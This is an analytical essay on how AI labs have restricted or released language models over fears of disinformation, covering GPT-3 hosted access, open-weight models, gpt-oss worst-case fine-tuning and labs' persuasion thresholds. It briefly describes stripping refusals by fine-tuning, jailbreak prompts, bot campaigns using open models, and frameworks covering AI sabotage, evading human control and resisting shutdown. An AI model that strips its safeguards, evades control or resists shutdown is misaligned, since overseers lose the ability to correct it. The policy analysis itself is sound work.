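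All three reasons favoured offering GPT-3 only through a hosted service, so outsiders can't tell how much safety counted. OpenAI had been criticised for withholding GPT-2 and earned nothing from it, but with GPT-3 its business model was to withhold the model and sell access. The safety reason may still be a good one, because a lab can close the account of someone who misuses a hosted model but can't take back a copy they have downloaded.

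At first, OpenAI reviewed every customer's application before it could go live. It asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It considered programs especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It thought applications were safer if they limited the length or topic of the text, or if a person checked it. Under its rules, it would end access for uses including spam and astroturfing.

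In November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, although it was close to the kind of open-ended program the company had been wary of two years earlier. A company can ask a few hundred business customers about their plans, but it cannot ask 100 million people a week. OpenAI therefore shifted from approving uses beforehand to looking for abuse afterwards.

### What a host can and can't see

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists customer checks, monitoring, filters and usage rules among the controls that a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. These controls work much better against some misuses than others. A request for help writing a computer virus usually looks suspicious, but a fake comment is harder to spot because it mainly deceives people about who is speaking, which the text doesn't reveal.

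An identity check links an account to a person or company, which deters people who fear exposure and makes it harder for banned users to return. But registered businesses, such as the marketing firms behind the fake net neutrality comments, run many fake comment and disinformation campaigns, and they could pass a check under their own names.

Usage rules give the host grounds to close an account, but whether someone has broken a rule against astroturfing depends on where the text ends up. Researchers in Zurich posted comments written by GPT-4o on Reddit for four months despite OpenAI's rules.

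A model can recognize misuse only if the prompt reveals it. ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because the user had explained its purpose. But a request for 80 words against a ban on gas heaters, written in the voice of a nurse, could come from a nurse who finds writing difficult or from a lobbying firm with a list of names to submit comments under. Refusing every such request would stop both, and people who want help expressing their own opinions probably far outnumber those who want to fake comments.

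Monitoring can reveal more than a single request does, because the host sees many requests together. OpenAI noticed operators who generated both a post and the replies to it, and others who had ChatGPT edit reports on their work. An operator who asks only for comments leaves fewer clues. If a campaign needed 10,000 comments and spread the work over 50 accounts and 30 days, each account would generate fewer than seven a day, less text than many ordinary users request. But the operator would have to create 50 accounts and keep them separate, and one mistake could link them.

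Banning someone from a hosted model does little to prevent misuse if they can switch to another model. The Russian network CopyCop, for example, replaced hosted models with altered copies of Meta's Llama 3.

### Georgetown tests GPT-3 as a propagandist

The first users of the API included researchers who wanted to know how useful GPT-3 would be for disinformation. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), received free access while the model was still closed to the public. They tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

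GPT-3 did best at writing many varied short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change, and needed little human help. It could develop a headline into a story, but consistently only after fine-tuning. It rewrote news articles from a different point of view reasonably well, and easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a person's help, it produced messages within minutes that were aimed at particular religious or racial groups.

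For the last task, the researchers selected short messages by GPT-3 on two foreign policy questions and showed them to survey respondents. After reading five of the messages, twice as many respondents opposed sanctions on China. This is a large relative change, but respondents answered right after reading, as in most later persuasion surveys.

GPT-3 did best at the task most like writing fake comments. Buchanan and colleagues had permission to use the model, so their work shows what a user can produce once the host has granted access, but not whether OpenAI would have noticed a real propagandist.

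Buchanan and colleagues recommended concentrating on the means of spreading disinformation, such as fake accounts, rather than on working out who or what wrote a text. Hosted access is a weak defence in this respect because the company that hosts the model sees mostly text, while the operators of the website where the comments appear can see the accounts, internet addresses and timing. Buchanan and colleagues also thought that China and Russia could probably train a similar model.

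### EleutherAI builds the alternative

Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019 to encourage cooperation among labs, but he favored openness with GPT-3. According to EleutherAI's own history, he founded the group with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. Its volunteers published GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in early 2022.

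EleutherAI defended these releases in a blog post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy. It first argued that some safety research requires the weights. An API returns only text, so researchers can't use it to study how a model works internally, and some abilities appear only in large models. The group considered models of GPT-3's size safe enough to study because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

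The post also argued that withholding the weights came too late, because more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that the method was simple and that anyone with enough money could follow it. According to the post, the most dangerous 1 per cent of attackers would do nearly all the harm, and they could afford to train their own models.

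Neither percentage is a measurement, and EleutherAI's progress partly contradicts the argument. GPT-NeoX came out more than a year and a half after GPT-3 and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so the GPT-3 paper had evidently not made it easy for volunteers to build a full-sized copy. The assumption about attackers is also doubtful for fake comments, since a 19-year-old submitted millions of them in the net neutrality case.

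EleutherAI called the fear of language models "security theatre". It argued that restricting a model to a paid API costs a large company little and lets it claim to have made the world safer, while troll farms and social media algorithms go on spreading disinformation. A disinformation campaign does need much more than text, but a restriction can still help even if other problems are worse. For example, Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released openly, and used it to flood 4chan with posts by undisclosed bots. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 prohibited intentional deception, so he would have risked losing access if he had used that hosted model.

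The group's supporters also objected to the power that hosted access gives to one company. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company (OpenAI, 2020). VentureBeat described the licence as exclusive and said it further restricted access. In a later written statement to the US Senate, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said that the decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on what such models can do, where they fail and how they are biased.

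OpenAI had a programme for academics. Tens of thousands applied, but it started with very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so the company decided which outsiders could examine its product and which questions came first. Hosted access let small businesses use a large model, as OpenAI had intended, but the company alone set the terms.

### From gated weights to free downloads

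Meta tried a compromise in May 2022 with OPT, a family of models whose largest version was as big as GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest. In February 2023 Meta released its next family, LLaMA, only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and copies spread by torrent.

The leak mattered because the LLaMA models were good and small. In Meta's own tests, the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most standard benchmarks, although it was less than a tenth of the size. People could run a comparable model on a good home computer less than three years after OpenAI restricted GPT-3.

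Meta stopped vetting applicants in July 2023, when it let anyone who accepted a licence download Llama 2. Llama 2 was still much weaker than the best hosted models. SemiAnalysis gave it an average score of 39.9 over four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, and nearly equalled GPT-4o in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

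### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. He finds the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a general index of ability, then counts the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
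|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, because the gap grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

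Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. Estimates of past gaps also depend on the test. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 equals the time since GPT-4o's release, but SemiAnalysis doesn't count GPT-4o as matched until five months later.

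Most of the leading publishers of open-weight models are now Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open-weight models released between January 2025 and August 2026, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss came from Chinese companies. A ban by one country would therefore leave most of these developers free to publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered banning open-weight models in summer 2026 and decided against it.

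A propagandist doesn't even need suitable hardware, because companies other than the developer host open-weight models. Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter, and on another company's servers, where customers could rent the official weights without that filter. The results, which covered persuasion and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), differed considerably between the two set-ups. The filter wasn't the only difference, since the model reasoned before answering in only one of them.

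### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It could not take the models back once they were published, so its researchers first tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

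Further training could make the model comply with almost every harmful request without reducing its general ability. But the altered model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This result contributed to the decision to release the original model.

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they chose from the categories in which OpenAI tracks the risk of severe harm. Persuasion was not among those categories, so they did not try to make the model maximally persuasive. OpenAI tested disinformation separately, using a set of jailbreak prompts that also covered abuse and hate. It reported that the larger gpt-oss model's answers were acceptable 99.3 per cent of the time and the smaller one's 98.2 per cent.

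These figures measure how the models, as OpenAI published them, respond to openly harmful requests. A determined propagandist could remove the refusals first. One who only wanted ordinary-looking comments would not need to, because requests for them are not obviously harmful.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains less. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks before release. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026 for use in the company's apps and API, and the weights followed on 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's principle of not publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

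Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the hacking ability of Moonshot's model was an unintended result of general training. It came partly from security texts in the training data and partly from security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming, then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything, on a test of exploiting real software flaws.

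| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the released model is still much better at hacking than K3. Better general training added much more hacking ability than the removal took away.

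Experiments in biology have had mixed results too. Casper and colleagues report that some teams greatly reduced what models know about biological threats by filtering their training texts, and that one did so for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training texts for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several sets of biology texts. Wallace and colleagues found that the halving made little difference. The model did about as well at biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full sets.

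### Could a lab remove persuasion in the same way?

Moonshot could find the material it wanted to remove because security exercises and texts about software flaws are recognisable. Persuasive writing is much harder to separate from other text. It includes product reviews, sermons, charity appeals, opinion columns, legal arguments and a large part of what people post on forums. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much of the ordinary prose that a model learns to write from.

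A narrower filter that removed only known propaganda sites and the posts of exposed fake accounts from the training data would achieve little, because an operator can put such examples in the prompt. Goldstein and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-3 three propaganda articles to imitate.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and does not durably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A likely reason is that an attacker can restore a style with a few examples but must teach the model many facts to restore a field of knowledge. Writing plausible comments is closer to a style. Weiss trained the smallest GPT-2 to do this with fewer than 19,000 real comments, and Dawkins and colleagues needed at most 2,000 tweets.

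In experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by telling them to use facts and evidence. A lab that removed a model's ability to gather facts in support of a conclusion would also make it worse at explaining a medical treatment or writing a school essay.

A lab has more control over the later stages of training. In the same experiments, OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o made it more persuasive. Before publishing weights, a developer could compare versions with and without each stage, as Moonshot did for hacking, and drop any stage that made the model much more persuasive but little more useful. Maier's detailed account of Moonshot's announcement doesn't mention such a test for persuasion. The test would be most relevant to long conversations. It would be less relevant to fake comments posted in bulk, which need to look ordinary and varied, because any competent general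 model can already write those.

### What a hosted-only policy still denies

Keeping a new model's weights private now does almost nothing to stop attackers from generating short fake comments. Weiss needed only the weakest version of GPT-2 to generate them in 2019, and far more capable models, such as the smaller gpt-oss, now run on a good home computer. Closed models lead open ones by three to ten months on difficult tests, but that hardly matters for a task that much older models could do.

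People with no technical skills may still find a hosted chatbot the easiest tool, and the host can catch some of those who misuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all found propagandists among their users, which is a good reason to keep monitoring hosted services. But a host can monitor its service whether or not it also publishes the model's weights. If it does publish them, it can no longer monitor the operators who switch to a private copy, but anyone who wants to switch can already use one of many open-weight models.

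Keeping a model's weights private may protect more against campaigns that depend on the newest abilities, such as holding long persuasive conversations or running a hundred accounts without human help. But current gaps between private and openly released models suggest that this protection lasts only months, about as long as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.

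## Do labs still hold models back over disinformation?

The leading AI labs still hold models back, but rarely for fear of fake news or fake comments. Since 2023 most have published safety frameworks, which list the dangers a company will test new models for and the precautions it will take if a model proves dangerous. The listed dangers are now mainly weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, removed it in 2025, and brought it back in a separate document in 2026 without setting a level that would stop a release.

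### A score that could block a release

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI chose four risks to track in its most advanced models: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, the model's ability to act on its own, and persuasion. It graded persuasion by comparing the model with people, because once a model has mastered a kind of persuasion, it can produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
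|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a poor article | Release it |
| Medium | Match a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | Match someone who can change opinion across a whole country | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Neither release it nor develop it further |

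The rules applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that first scored high if safeguards brought its score down to medium.

A generator of ordinary-looking comments would probably have scored medium at most. OpenAI recognised that a medium model could do the work of many low-paid, moderately skilled people, which is what a fake-comment campaign needs, but it still allowed itself to release such models. It reserved the high and critical levels for exceptionally persuasive models.

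OpenAI's medium and high thresholds for persuasion, which it called speculative, were also very far apart. Leading models have since matched or beaten elite debaters, who presumably argue better than a random person, but this doesn't show that a model could sway a whole country.

### Deep research stays out of the API

OpenAI came closest to withholding a model over persuasion in February 2025. It had just launched deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report with sources. In a safety report later that month, OpenAI wrote that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT, not through the API, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It had rated the model medium for persuasion, so its framework would have allowed a full release.

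Treating ChatGPT and API access differently makes sense for disinformation. A ChatGPT user has to type each request and copy out the answer, whereas a program connected to the API can request thousands of texts and pass them straight to fake accounts. But deep research was too slow and expensive for producing comments in bulk. It would have been more useful to a propagandist for writing long articles with real sources or gathering facts to discredit someone.

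In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so a persuasion score could no longer block a release. In late June, about four months after announcing the restriction, it made deep research models available through the API. The timing does not prove that the rule change led to the release, since OpenAI may have had other reasons to try an expensive tool on ChatGPT users first.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

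The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit them and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. The right-hand column below shows one way to apply each criterion to persuasion.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion by AI |
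|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to severe harm | Arguable, for example through a manipulated election |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Partly met, since experiments measure changes of opinion but not their effect on a country |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful |
| Net new | Harm that people could not cause with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Doubtful for fake comments, more plausible for long conversations |
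| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Mixed, since opinions drift back but election results stand |

Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet, because a manipulated election could damage a whole country without causing deaths or losses that anyone could trace to a model. But OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 under a similar definition of catastrophe, which covered economic damage on the same scale or severe harm to "many individuals". The company therefore changed its judgement about persuasion more than its standard for how severe a harm must be.

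In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. None of these measures requires OpenAI to measure a model's persuasiveness before release or to delay a model that scores too high, though they may well do more against fake comments than a persuasion test would.

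The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted some of the other changes but not the removal of persuasion. He had considered it one of the best parts of the first version because other labs' frameworks lacked it. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". OpenAI created these categories for dangers that do not meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and moved nuclear weapons into one. This objection is strong because OpenAI could have accepted that persuasion failed the criteria and still committed to studying it.

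Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for a different change, dropping its requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. The new framework still mentions fine-tuning as part of testing when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, so Adler's complaint applies mainly to hosted models. Customers can fine-tune these too, as researchers did to make GPT-4o's tweets undetectable.

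### Manipulation returns without a threshold

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four main risks, defined to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This definition is closer to the fears of 2019 than the 2023 levels were, because it covers organised campaigns as well as unusually persuasive models.

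For hacking, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three levels of ability. For manipulation, it describes no levels and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand.

This view has some merit, since testing a model can't show who will post its text, and OpenAI has caught real campaigns by monitoring how people use ChatGPT. But for an open-weight release such as gpt-oss, OpenAI has no manipulation threshold to apply before release and no way to monitor users afterwards.

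### Google's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the dangers for which it defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and if the likely additional harm is severe.

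Much of this definition does not fit fake comments. Readers of a comment under a news story do not interact with the model that wrote it, and a campaign can do damage without substantially changing any one reader's beliefs. The threshold better fits a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous decision about their health or money, or that argues with millions of voters individually.

Google could still release a model that reached the threshold. It would first add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and an internal body would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Google may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, which lets the least cautious developer lower the standard.

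Google also recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches this level, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than other dangers and that society can defend itself. Hugh Zhang argued similarly in 2019, saying he expected the public to learn to distrust machine-written text.

When Google announced the threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation that use human participants, according to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the method Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers first measure each participant's attitude to a subject. They then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model with less explicit steering. Afterwards they measure the participants' attitudes again, give them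 a chance to act on their views, and explain the study to them.

The researchers measure both efficacy, meaning whether manipulation works, and propensity, meaning how readily the model tries it. A model might manipulate people very well when told to but rarely do so otherwise. Efficacy is more relevant to deliberate misuse, since a propagandist can tell the model to manipulate people. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached any of its critical levels.

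Google still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. In April 2026 it added earlier warning levels for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the update but noted that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens if its teams disagree.

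### What the other developers say

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, none of which concerns persuasion. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced that framework in December 2025, so it may have added it later to satisfy European rules.

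The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight companies' frameworks and found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The table combines that comparison with the later documents.

| Developer | Date of document | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework | April 2025 | Removed |
| OpenAI, legal framework | May 2026 | Included, but without levels |
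| Google | April 2026 | Exploratory threshold |
| Anthropic, own policy | July 2026 | No threshold |
| Anthropic, legal framework | December 2025 | Included by July 2026 |
| Meta | July 2025 | No threshold |
| xAI | August 2025 | No threshold |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None by November 2025 | – |

Meta set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and xAI focused on similar misuses and on loss of control. Z.ai has since co-written the risk framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues. Even without a framework, Chinese companies cannot ignore disinformation, because since 2023 Chinese law has required public AI services to prevent false and politically forbidden content. That law covers services in China but not what people elsewhere do with downloaded weights.

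A written rule may also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

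### Hacking takes the place of fake news

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 much as OpenAI had handled GPT-2. It announced the model but limited access, this time because of a leap in hacking ability. Selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Hacking is not one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy, so a company's written thresholds do not fully predict what it will withhold.

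Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The delay also had a definite purpose, to give defenders a head start. In June, about two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

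OpenAI also warned on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. If a model reaches the critical level for hacking, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI has no such rule for persuasion.

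On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that he wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei also delayed training the next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explained that this did not affect the models already available.

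Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

The filters probably target hacking and weapons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, linked the new safeguards to unauthorised hacking. In its July policy, Anthropic described filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also restricts hacking requests, from writing ransomware to searching for software flaws, but lets security professionals apply for wider access. Such filters would do little against fake comments, since requests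 to write them usually look harmless.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places additional binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers one voluntary way to meet them, and its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks developers must assess, along with weapons, hacking and loss of control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

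The code gives labs a legal reason to study manipulation, but it sets no persuasion score above which they must withhold a model. OpenAI's document shows that a company may think it can comply without defining levels for this risk. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban applies to particular systems and uses, so it does not stop a developer from publishing a general text generator.

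The Act's labelling duties are more relevant to fake comments. Developers must mark machine-generated text so that software can recognise it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write texts that inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

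China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to generated content and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Platforms must look for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be machine-made. A service may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

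Neither set of rules is likely to stop a determined campaign. Data stored with a file is lost when someone copies a sentence into a comment box, and hidden patterns in the wording are hard to detect in short texts. A propaganda site could also use the EU's exception for reviewed text by employing an editor. The rules will have more effect on companies that want to obey the law, and the Chinese requirement to keep records could help investigators trace a campaign afterwards.

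### A smaller danger or a convenient omission?

Labs may have stopped holding models back over disinformation because they learned it was pointless. Most of the campaigns they have uncovered attracted few readers, and in the best test of everyday chatbot use, covert persuasion had little effect. Withholding a new model also doesn't stop propagandists from generating text, since they can download many others, but withholding one with new hacking abilities can still help defenders. On this view, labs moved their effort to dangers they could measure and reduce.

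The less flattering explanation is that a strict limit on persuasion could block a company's best product, because a model that explains things clearly and adapts to its user is both more useful and more persuasive. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category while its models were becoming more persuasive, soon after it had kept one of them out of its API. It then added manipulation back in a document written to satisfy the law, but set no level that could stop a release.

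The first explanation is much more convincing for fake comments. Even OpenAI's 2023 rules would have allowed a competent comment generator, and older public models can already write good enough comments. Commercial convenience can't explain why Anthropic would pause releases over hacking but not over fake comments, since either pause would cost it money.

The second explanation is more convincing for long, persuasive conversations, where the newest models may be better than anything a propagandist can download. OpenAI is right that the science is immature, but that is a reason to do more tests, and Google has shown that a company can run them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it dropped persuasion for commercial reasons. But it could have kept persuasion as a research category without delaying any models, and it has not explained why it didn't.
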